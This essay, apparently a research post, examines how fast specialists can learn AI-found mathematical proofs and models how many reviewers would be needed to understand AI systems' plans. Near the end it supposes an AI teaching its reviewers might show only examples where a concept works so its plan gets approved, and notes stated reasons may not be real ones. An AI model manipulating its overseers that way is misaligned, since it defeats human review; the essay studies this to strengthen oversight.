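These are counts of solved problems, and the number of new ideas is probably smaller, because a single idea can settle several problems and some proofs mostly apply known techniques to new problems. Nobody has counted how many of the results contain something a specialist would have to learn.

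### Checking is faster than understanding

OpenAI supplied a version in Lean, a proof assistant, for 42% of the October manuscripts. A person or an AI system writes each definition and step of a proof in Lean's formal language, and a small program checks that every step follows from earlier ones. A mathematician who trusts the program can be sure that the proof is valid without reading it.

Checking a proof by computer used to be slow. In 2014, the mathematician Thomas Hales and a large team finished a computer check of his proof about the densest way to stack spheres, after 11 years of work. The classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the building blocks of finite symmetry, has a proof of some 15,000 pages. Discussing a computer check of that proof, a user wrote in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2024) that it would be "hopeless trying to get humans to do it",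 but expected that AI might soon manage the job. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math announced that dozens of AI agents, directed by its staff, had completed the check in 24 days. The agents found errors in the published arguments, most of them minor. But a computer check does not teach anyone the proof, so the 24 days don't show how long a person would need to learn it.

Lean also cannot check whether a formal statement means what people think it means. OpenAI's model proved that Yang–Mills theory, the mathematics behind the force that holds atomic nuclei together, exists as a rigorous theory in four dimensions. The company asked five physicists, led by the Nobel laureate David Gross, to review the work. *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) explains that the computer settles whether the proof is valid, and that the hard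 question is "whether the theorem proved is the one announced".

The formal theorem that OpenAI first offered was slightly too weak to show that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. The committee devised stronger tests, and the proof passed them. By 25 November, about a month after OpenAI's announcement, the committee's five leading specialists had established what had been proved. They had reported on the first submission and were releasing the rest marked as unassessed. The effort to help physicists understand the work was only beginning, with meetings still being planned.

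OpenAI's model also disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that the time needed to decide whether a logical formula can be true grows exponentially with the number of variables. Hundreds of papers had relied on it. Zhang (2026), a Chinese news report, quotes an open letter from Russell Impagliazzo, Ramamohan Paturi and Ryan Williams, who are leading the work of explaining the result. They write that after such a result has been checked, other people must be able to reconstruct it, challenge it and build on it. This standard is demanding, and similar to what a reviewer of an AI system's plan would need.

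The mathematician Terence Tao calls the process digestion. On the day of the Riemann proof, his post *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) ranked three new results from most to least digested. The first was a proof that the Euler equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds. Alpöge, Tristan Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu had written it for human readers, with heavy use of AI, and had also checked it in Lean. The Riemann result came last. How much people had worked on the written argument may explain the difference better than time since publication, which is probably not the main reason because all three results appeared in the same post.

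Mathematicians can be slow to understand a result even when it is easy to state. In August, Tao (2026) wrote *A partial digestion of the HRT counterexample*, about a conjecture in time-frequency analysis. The conjecture holds that no finite combination of different copies of a function, shifted in time and in frequency, can cancel out exactly. One function that breaks this rule is enough to disprove the conjecture, but confirming that the function breaks it is easier than seeing why such a function exists. Tao described the post as only a partial account.

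### Five weeks with the local smoothing proof

The proof of the local smoothing conjecture is a good test case because its dates are known and specialists began writing about it almost immediately.

A circular ripple moving inward on a pond becomes very tall for an instant at the centre, and is much lower just before and after. In 1991 Christopher Sogge conjectured that waves always behave roughly like this, with their most extreme focusing lasting only briefly. Yang (2026) writes in another Chinese news report that Larry Guth, Hong Wang and Ruixiang Zhang proved the two-dimensional case in 2019. On 18 October 2026, OpenAI's model found a proof for every dimension, using a new auxiliary equation. The company had a Lean version of the proof the next day and published both on 26 October. The result also settles two other famous conjectures.

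OpenAI changed how it released this work after criticism of its October papers. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, OpenAI calls its manuscripts "raw research data" and says it asked outside experts to act as "shepherds" and organise groups to understand the results. The experts on local smoothing advised the company to publish the proof immediately.

In November, within about five weeks of publication, specialists had an explanation in their own terms, *OpenAI's proof of the local smoothing conjecture* (2026). It presents the proof from the point of view of harmonic analysis, the field that studies how waves combine. Its central estimate, in simplified form, is

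average size of the wave between times 1 and 2 ≤ C × (log R)^(2/p) × size of the wave at the start

Here R measures how rapidly the wave oscillates, C is a constant that does not depend on R, and p sets how heavily the averages weight tall peaks. In two dimensions the critical value of p is 4. At the worst moment, the wave can grow by a factor of about R^(1/4), which is 1,000 when R is a trillion. For the same R, the estimate limits the average growth over the time interval to a factor of about 5, ignoring constants.

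The paper also asks whether this limit is as low as possible. It gives an example in which the growth is at least (log R)^(1/p), or about 2.3 for the same wave. The lowest possible limit is somewhere between the two, and finding it is a new problem. Raising this question is good evidence of understanding, because a person who has only checked a proof has no reason to notice that there may be room to improve it.

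Parts of the explanation also use techniques familiar to specialists. For example, it replaces a single region of space with infinitely many copies spaced 100 units apart. The copies hardly affect one another because a wave travels at most two units in the time considered. An analyst can understand this step almost immediately, while a newcomer would have to work through several lines of inequalities.

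The first explanation took at most five weeks to appear, but that is only a rough guide to the hours of work it required. A specialist who started on the day of release and worked full time would have put in about 200 hours by the end of November. The true figure could be much lower, especially if AI models helped to explain difficult steps. These estimates also apply only to people with an exceptional head start. Harmonic analysts had worked on this conjecture for 35 years, so they knew the obstacles and partial results and could see what the new equation was for. A good mathematician from another field would need much longer, and the paper does not show how many people can now use the method on a new problem.

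### Results that nobody has chosen to study

Mathematicians choose what to read, and a solution to a famous problem attracts readers immediately, so the local smoothing proof is probably among the AI-found results they understand fastest. Hundreds of results released on 6 October have had less attention. Signal Desk's *'Pure insanity'* (2026) summarises a report in The Verge under a headline predicting that mathematicians will need years to make sense of them. That was a guess made three days after the release.

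The way the papers are written probably adds to the delay. Calegari (2026), in *Mathematics has changed. Let’s act like it*, finds "some tremendous ideas" in them but calls them "atrociously written" and says that some are wrong. Leech and colleagues found that within four days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which they consider normal for research at this level. They also note that only ten of the proofs came with the prompts and a summary of the model's attempts, so readers of the others can see the final argument but not what the model tried before it. A month later, Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reported that the company's lack of transparency was still causing problems.

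Some mathematicians recognised ideas in the AI solutions within hours. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer describes a favourite trick, which replaces a curved space with a related object from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave over long periods. He found this trick, along with two recent papers that use it, in the solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart".

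Sauer already knew the chunk and only had to see why it worked in two new places. Specialists who already know the main idea should be able to learn proofs like these fairly quickly, if they happen to read them. But the trick comes from a different part of mathematics than the problems do, so the people who care most about a solution may not know its main idea.

Academic rewards also affect how long understanding takes. *If math is more than proof* (Sanderson, 2026) argues that mathematicians have long treated new proofs as a stand-in for their real aim, human understanding. Sanderson, who makes popular mathematics videos, proposes giving academic credit for a "motivated explanation", one that shows why someone would think of the argument. If researchers get little credit for explaining a machine's proof, many will spend their time on something else. A proof that is still unexplained after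 a year may be very hard, or may have had no readers. We can't tell which by observation alone, so nobody yet knows whether any of these results is among the discoveries that, as Brinkmann and colleagues put it, people can use but not learn.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson thinks mathematicians could lose practical benefits by leaving the 372 papers unread. One of the October results is a method for computing Fourier transforms, which break a signal into its frequencies. The method is faster in theory than the standard one, but the improvement is far too small to be useful. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Aaronson expects that mathematicians could do many new things with the ideas in the papers, some of them practical, "if and when" they understand those ideas. The alternative, he says, is to leave both the understanding and the applications to AI.

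Some mathematicians want computers to check proofs until people can understand them. Sizov (2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes guidelines from a nine-member advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, which stressed human understanding and suggested formalising proofs that people do not understand. This works for theorems, because people can rely on a theorem if they have a valid proof of the right statement. But there is no equivalent of the proof checker Lean to certify that a plan for building a power station or training a new AI system is a good idea.

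### Human proofs also take years to absorb

Mathematicians were slow to understand difficult proofs long before AI wrote any. Grigori Perelman proved the Poincaré conjecture, a century-old question about three-dimensional spaces, in three papers posted between November 2002 and July 2003. The papers total fewer than 70 pages and leave out many details. Perelman lectured on the work in the United States in 2003. Three pairs of mathematicians (Bruce Kleiner and John Lott, Huai-Dong Cao and Xi-Ping Zhu, and John Morgan and Gang Tian) worked through the argument and released complete accounts, hundreds of pages long, in 2006.

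That is over three years, compared with five weeks for local smoothing, but the comparison is too favorable to the AI proof. Kleiner and Lott posted their first notes on Perelman's work after some months, in 2003, and a first explanatory paper on local smoothing is closer to those notes than to the books of 2006. Perelman's readers also had to find out whether the proof was right, so when they got stuck on a step, they could not be sure whether they had missed something or he had made a mistake. Someone stuck on a Lean-checked proof knows that the step is valid and can concentrate on why. This should make learning faster, although Perelman's readers could ask him questions at a lecture.

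The classification of finite simple groups took far longer. Scientific American reported in 2015 that the proof was scattered across hundreds of articles by more than 100 authors, and that four mathematicians had published a 350-page overview of it. *Rewriting the enormous theorem* (Thomas, 2015) describes a group of mathematicians who were still only partway through rewriting the whole proof, decades after experts first declared it complete.

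In the meantime, other mathematicians used the theorem, though hardly any of them had read the proof. Remmert and Waldecker's *Big mathematics* treats trust and consensus as part of the history of the classification. Mathematicians have relied on each other's understanding for decades, which is a problem for a strict version of the rule that reviewers should approve only what they understand. But each part of the classification had at least one author who had thought it through and could answer for it. Reviewers could divide up an AI system's plan in the same way, as long as someone on the team learns each part and someone understands how the parts fit together.

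### Longer training for each generation

A growing stock of knowledge also lengthens the training of people who have yet to enter a field. The economist Benjamin Jones called this the burden of knowledge. In *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009), Jones used American patent records to show that the age at which inventors got their first patent was rising by about 0.6 years per decade. Inventors were also becoming more specialised and working in larger teams, with average team size growing by about 17% per decade. Jones's *Age and Great Invention* (2010) found that Nobel laureates and great inventors at the end of the twentieth century began producing major ideas about eight years later in life than their predecessors had at its start.

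Jones argues that newcomers have more to learn before they reach the frontier, and that they cope by learning a narrower area and relying on colleagues for the rest. The evidence fits this explanation well, but other changes, such as longer degrees and more expensive research equipment, could produce the same trends. Inventors and laureates in science may also differ from mathematicians, who need little equipment and can start young.

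New knowledge can reduce how much students have to learn, because a better explanation can replace hundreds of pages of older work. Students now learn calculus in months, although mathematicians took generations to develop it. An AI proof that settles three conjectures with one equation might shorten a student's reading list once someone has turned it into a textbook chapter.

For now, the research frontier moves while students train. In *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026), experts told Siobhan Roberts of The New York Times that the upheaval would affect students most, especially graduate students about to enter the profession. A doctoral student who started in 2024 on one of the problems that djbinder counted may have seen it solved before finishing the background reading. Jones measured changes of less than a year per decade, in a period when people made the discoveries and could train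 their successors. His figures are a poor guide to a field that resolves more of its leading problems in six months than in the previous three decades.

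## Comparing teaching time with the pace of AI discovery

Specialists took up to five weeks to explain one AI proof in their own terms, while OpenAI released manuscripts on 372 problems in a day. These figures don't establish that people can't keep up, because they compare the learning time of a few specialists with AI output across all of mathematics.

### The argument that teaching is too slow

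The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. To judge an AI system's plan, a reviewer must know the concepts it depends on.
2. A person can learn new concepts only at a limited rate.
3. AI systems produce new concepts faster than that.
4. Therefore review falls behind, or people leave some of what AI systems can do unused.

Nobody seems to have published this exact argument, but several writers came close in 2026. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) warns that it may become infeasible for any human scientist to carefully review much of their own field. Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, make the weaker claim that if AI output grows faster than people can absorb it, people will understand a shrinking share of what is known.

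*The Industrialization of Research* (2026) raises a different worry, that people may never understand some AI theories, just as grandmasters can't always explain a chess engine's moves. If most new concepts were like that, teaching speed would hardly matter. The AlphaZero lesson is some evidence against this, although the researchers had already removed the concepts that another neural network couldn't learn.

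Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't quite follow. Premise 2 limits what one person can learn, but a team can divide the concepts among its members. The argument also needs a premise that limits the size or speed of the team.

### Can people judge a plan without its concepts?

Doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century without fully understanding how it works, and they still use lithium that way. Heidari and Mohseni use these examples to distinguish verified findings from understood ones. A finding is verified when someone has checked it by methods the scientific community accepts, and understood when members of that community can also explain, defend and challenge it. Heidari and Mohseni would let people use a verified finding before anyone understands it, as long as it is labelled and any argument relying on it mentions the gap in understanding.

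A reviewer doesn't need to know how an AI system came up with an idea if the justification for it is good. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (2026) borrows the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's distinction between how scientists arrive at an idea and how they justify it. But the paper also warns that the reasons an AI system gives may not be its real ones. This matters more for a plan than for a theorem, because a plan can serve a purpose that its written justification leaves out.

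Premise 1 is therefore too strong as a general rule, but the exceptions are cases where people can test a discovery without understanding it. Doctors can give a drug to some patients and not others, compare the results and stop if something goes wrong. A proof checker can verify the proof of a theorem. A plan to hand a country's power grid to a new control system allows neither kind of test, because people would carry it out once and might not be able to reverse it.

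Understanding part of a plan may sometimes be enough. In the 1970s, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours suffice for any flat map, using a computer to check more cases than a person could. Heidari and Mohseni point out that mathematicians accepted the proof partly because people had designed its strategy and could understand the program. Similarly, a reviewer might learn the ideas behind a plan's strategy and leave the details to tests.

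One option is to have other AI systems check what people can't. *The Socratic PAUSE* (2026) objects that agreement among AI models is not independent verification, and *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a survey of AI tools for research, found that the tools are better at producing results than at verifying them. This is a good objection to relying on an untested checker, but it is weaker where people can plant errors in a plan and count how many the checker misses.

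### How quickly can an expert learn?

Premise 2 is safe to accept, but the limit varies widely. People have learned a one-sentence strategy within a 14-minute study, while the first explanation of the local smoothing proof may have taken a specialist up to 200 hours. The best reason to expect short teaching times is that experts can quickly add a concept that fits a template they already have.

Working in the right field doesn't guarantee that someone can keep a new concept in mind. In *Even more on AI and math*, a researcher describes an AI proof that solved a problem the researcher had posed and failed to solve years earlier. The problem was in the researcher's own area, but the intuition behind the proof was hard to see and there was too much new notation to keep in mind at once. The researcher and a colleague asked AI to look for faults in the proof, and it found none. The researcher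 still didn't feel able to stop there, and decided that the easiest course was to prove the result independently.

Chunking theory predicts this kind of difficulty when a proof has many unfamiliar parts. But this is only one case, and a better-written proof might have been less difficult.

Chess players remember mirror-image positions less well than normal ones, which suggests that an expert who has learned a concept may still fail to recognise it in a different setting. Extra examples help, but they add hours of teaching.

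Bodkin and colleagues suggest a rough figure for the time it takes to learn a large set of connected ideas. If the expert on an important AI system leaves the company, they would give the remaining staff two months to rebuild the expert's understanding or stop contributing to the system. This is a judgement about a reasonable deadline, not a measurement, but it concerns professionals with access to the code and its documentation, which is close to a reviewer's situation.

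### How quickly do new concepts arrive?

The evidence for premise 3 is uneven. *Q* (2026), an August note hosted by the evaluation organisation METR, collected public records of discoveries in several fields. Reports of security flaws had risen sharply. The encryption library OpenSSL disclosed 6 in all of 2025 and 39 by early August 2026. Mathematics had probably sped up too, and new papers in combinatorics rose from 377 in January to 743 in July. But none of seven long-running records of algorithmic efficiency had clearly accelerated. In one of them, the chess program Stockfish kept gaining about 50 rating points a year.

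The note predates the October release of 372 results and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so it understates the current pace in mathematics. It also covers only public discoveries, and AI companies may be making faster progress on their own algorithms without announcing it.

None of these records counts concepts. Most security flaws are probably new examples of familiar mistakes, which an experienced engineer can understand without learning a new concept.

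The mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki, cited in the note, expected AI to settle more than 1,000 conjectures every month. Naskręcki thought AI would have solved 99% of current questions by the end of 2026, with "not so many of them actually understood". The note calls this an extreme view.

AI systems produce new results faster than any one person can learn them. It is an open question whether they also produce new concepts faster than a team of reviewers can learn them, and the answer probably differs between fields.

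### What happens when review falls behind

Reviewers who fall behind may keep approving plans while giving each one less and less thought. Some evidence comes from patent offices, where examiners get fewer hours per application after a promotion. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, cites research showing that they then search less and grant more patents, and that these patents are less valid on average.

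*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes "oversight saturation", in which repeated requests for approval wear reviewers down until they approve by reflex. Over time, reviewers may also lose the skills they need to do the job. This can continue unnoticed for a long time before anything goes wrong.

Some researchers at AI companies describe something similar in their own work. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, who barely looks at raw code any more and wrote that people are losing "the ability and the will to take true ownership" of research done by models. This is one person's impression, but Selsam ought to be well placed to keep up.

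The conclusion allows only two outcomes, falling behind or leaving capability unused. Heidari and Mohseni's labels allow a third, using some findings now and explaining them later. They would start by explaining the findings whose failure would be damaging or hard to reverse and those that many other findings depend on. Explaining later is sensible for a new drug that has passed its trials, but a plan that nobody can test or undo has to be explained before it is used.

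### How many reviewers would it take?

A simple model shows when a team could keep up. Suppose AI systems produce g new concepts a month and a reviewer needs h hours to learn each one. Learning them all takes g × h hours a month. If the team already knows N concepts and each needs m hours of revision a month, upkeep takes another m × N hours. If r reviewers must know every concept and each reviewer can study for T hours a month, then

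number of reviewers = r × (g × h + m × N) / T

The cases below assume that three people learn each concept, so that the team can compare opinions and still understand the concept if one of them resigns. They also assume 40 hours of study a month, about a quarter of a full-time job. Nobody has measured how much revision people need to retain such concepts, so the cases assume that each month's revision takes one-fiftieth of the original learning time. A concept that took 20 hours to learn would need 24 minutes of revision a month.

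The slow case uses djbinder's count of 32 leading open problems resolved in six months, or about five a month. It assumes that each problem brings one new concept that takes four hours to learn, the top of the range estimated from the AlphaZero lesson.

In the middle scenario, AI companies release as many results every month as OpenAI did on 6 October, and one result in ten contains an idea that specialists have to learn. That makes about 40 new concepts a month. The 20-hour learning time is an assumption with no data behind it.

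The fast scenario assumes that AI proves 1,000 conjectures a month, Naskręcki's figure, and that every proof contains a new concept. It also assumes that each concept takes 100 hours to learn, half the upper limit for the local smoothing explanation.

| Case | New concepts a month | Hours to learn each | Reviewers at the start | After one year | After five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 5 | 4 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 3.3 |
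| Middle | 40 | 20 | 60 | 74 | 132 |
| Fast | 1,000 | 100 | 7,500 | 9,300 | 16,500 |

The slow case needs only a handful of people. The formula gives 1.5 reviewers at the start, but each concept needs three people, so the team would be three people using half their study time. The middle case would need 60 people, whose study time adds up to about 15 full-time jobs. A large company or a national institute could afford that.

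The fast case would probably be impossible. It needs thousands of people able to follow research-level proofs, and taking them from other research jobs would slow that research down. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* also points out that top experts are a minority of trained researchers and that research taste, the sense of which questions are worth pursuing, is hard to teach.

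The fast case needs 5,000 times as many reviewers as the slow one because discovery is 200 times faster and learning takes 25 times longer. A good estimate of how many AI results contain something new to learn would therefore narrow this range more than better measurements of teaching time would.

The model also assumes a constant pace. Naito studied a similar formula for institutions such as patent offices, where the work grows by a fixed percentage each year but the number of reviewers grows more slowly. If the work grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers postpones overload by only

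log 2 / log 1.3 = 2.6 years

A one-time 95% cut in the work offsets 11.4 years of growth. Naito's growth rates are assumptions, but the reasoning also applies to teaching. A method that halves the hours per concept would offset the same 2.6 years of growth, or less if discovery speeds up more than Naito assumes. If the number of new concepts doubled every six months, as the number of combinatorics papers recently did, the method would offset six months.

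Naito therefore recommends limiting how much work enters review. His paper is about institutions where anyone can submit work, such as patent offices, which can't easily tell inventors to stop. But a company that reviews its own AI system's plans can tell the system to submit fewer plans or to rely on ideas the reviewers already know. That prevents overload but gives up some of what the system could do.

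### The growing cost of remembering

In all three cases the number of reviewers more than doubles in five years, although the pace of discovery stays the same, because the team has more concepts to keep fresh each month. Keeping a concept fresh takes one-fiftieth of its learning time each month, so after 50 months the team spends as many hours on revision as on learning new concepts.

A single reviewer reaches a limit too. With the middle figures, a reviewer with 40 hours a month can learn two concepts a month at first. Each concept already learned takes 0.4 hours a month from new learning, so a reviewer who knows n concepts can add

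(40 − 0.4 × n) / 20 concepts a month

Learning 50 concepts takes the reviewer almost three years, and by then the rate has fallen to one new concept a month. At 100 concepts, the reviewer would spend every study hour revising and would learn nothing new.

Experiments with flashcards suggest this trade-off is real. *Unbounded Human Learning* (Reddy, 2016) modelled a common system in which learners see a card less often each time they remember it. The model predicted that if new cards arrived too quickly, learning would suddenly get much worse instead of declining gradually. An experiment with online participants confirmed this. Mathematical ideas are much more complex than flashcards, so it is unknown how quickly they could arrive before they overwhelmed reviewers.

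The upkeep figure may be too high. People forget more slowly after each successful revision, so an old concept should need less time than a new one. The best schedule in *Optimizing Human Learning* (2017) has learners revise an item more often the more likely they are to have forgotten it, so they spend little time on what they know well. Teams can also drop concepts that no current plan uses. If they did this after two years, the middle case would level off at about 89 reviewers.

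### Delays that more reviewers can't shorten

The formula gives the size of the team needed, but not how long a plan must wait while reviewers learn the concepts behind it. Suppose a plan depends on 12 new concepts, and each one requires understanding the one before. At 20 hours per concept, a reviewer would need 240 hours of study, or six months at 40 hours a month. A thousand reviewers would also need six months, because they can't divide the concepts among themselves. At the middle pace, AI systems would produce another 240 concepts in that time.

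Studying full-time would cut the delay to about six weeks, as would reducing the hours per concept to a quarter. The team could also start studying before the plan arrives, if someone could tell which concepts they were likely to need.

Extra people help when the concepts don't all depend on one another. If the 12 concepts form three separate chains of four, three specialists can each learn one chain in two months. Even in a single chain, a mathematician can sometimes start in the middle by taking an earlier theorem as given. Taking an earlier step as given is risky when reviewing a plan, because the step may hold only under conditions that the next reviewer doesn't know about.

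### Dividing the concepts among specialists

Reviewers already specialise in this model, since only three people learn each concept. If every reviewer had to learn everything, no number of reviewers would be enough at the middle pace, because each would need 800 hours of learning a month. Bodkin and colleagues ask for only one person who can answer for each important aspect of a piece of research. Having one person learn each concept would cut the number of reviewers needed at the middle pace from 60 to 20, but the team would lose a concept whenever someone left.

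Specialists may also miss problems that arise when two concepts interact. Twelve concepts form 66 possible pairs. Three specialists who know four concepts each can examine the 18 pairs within their own areas, which leaves 48 pairs that no single person understands. Most of those pairs probably don't interact, but people are unlikely to notice the ones that do unless someone looks for them.

Heidari and Mohseni accept that a group can understand something that no member fully grasps. They also take up the philosopher Kenneth Boyd's warning that group understanding becomes empty if no member has to grasp anything. A team could avoid this by having one person learn how the parts fit together. Bodkin and colleagues' audits include questions about how a system's components work together.

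### Teaching the most useful concepts first

A reviewer doesn't have to learn every concept if a few support most of the plans. In Proofs and Prompts, Roman Sauer recognised one familiar trick in two AI solutions to very different problems. In the middle case, if eight of the 40 concepts a month supported most of the plans, a team that learned only those eight would need 12 reviewers at the start instead of 60.

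Choosing the eight is harder. A team can count how many existing results rely on an idea, but an idea that matters for next year's plans may appear in only one paper today. Some concepts will also be both rare and important. A plan for a new kind of reactor might depend on an idea that no other plan uses, and a mistake about that idea could be disastrous. Heidari and Mohseni's order of priority allows for this because it is based on how serious a failure would be as well as how many findings depend on an idea.

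Each reuse may also need some teaching. Someone who had just learned Sauer's trick from one solution might not have recognised it in the other.

### Letting the AI system teach

AI systems could also help with the teaching. In 2025, Been Kim, John Hewitt and colleagues at Google DeepMind wrote in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* that human understanding "risks being outpaced" by advances in language models. They proposed that a model teach people about itself in a long conversation, during which it works out what the learner already knows.

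One proposal draws on the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who thought that people learn most from tasks slightly beyond what they can do alone. If a chess player understands sacrifices but struggles with slow, strategic positions, a model could use that information to choose puzzles at the right level. A related method by Hewitt adds a new word to a model's vocabulary for one of the model's own concepts, such as its standard for a good answer. The learner can then discuss the concept directly with the model. This addresses the problem, raised in *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026), of expressing machine discoveries in a vocabulary that human scientists can understand.

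Kim and colleagues would test learners on new cases or, if nobody can look up the right answers, measure whether they get better at the task itself, such as by checking whether a chess player's rating rises. They have not yet shown that their approach helps people learn faster. Even if it does, cutting the learning time in the fast case from 100 hours to 10 would still leave a need for 750 reviewers at the start.

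They also identify two weaknesses in the method. Models often don't know why they behave as they do, just as native speakers can't always explain their own grammar. The method also relies on a cooperative model, so it may not suit high-stakes decisions about a model that might be deceiving people.

Reviewers face that problem because the system teaching them may be the one whose plan they have to judge. To get its plan approved, the system could explain the concept accurately but show only examples in which the concept works. The reviewers would pass a test on similar examples and approve the plan with more confidence than before. The system could also choose examples this way unintentionally, if training had rewarded it for explanations that people find convincing.

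Kim and colleagues suggest checking a model's explanations against what happens inside it by switching parts of the model off, or making them more active, and asking it to explain the effects. A deceptive model would have to keep its story consistent with changes it didn't expect. They also hoped that people would make use of the period when models were mostly cooperative and their knowledge was mostly not superhuman. In mathematics, the condition about knowledge no longer holds.

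*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) proposes judging AI systems that do research partly by whether their explanations improve human performance, so that scientists can use a discovery to make correct predictions, design experiments or solve problems that they couldn't solve before. Michie set the same standard for machine teachers in 1988. King adds that an explanation must be faithful to the evidence and reasoning behind the discovery, so a simplified story isn't enough, even if it helps people do well on a test.

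King's test catches a misleading teacher only if someone else writes the questions, and includes cases in which the concept fails.

Testing a sample of work costs much less than teaching. Bodkin and colleagues suggest a limit of about 90 minutes for the meeting in each comprehension audit. If people don't understand a share f of the work, the chance that n randomly chosen audits find at least one failure is

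1 − (1 − f)^n

If people don't understand a quarter of the work, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If they don't understand a twentieth of it, reaching the same chance takes 90 audits. These audits can show that a team has fallen behind, but the team still has to do the missing hours of study.
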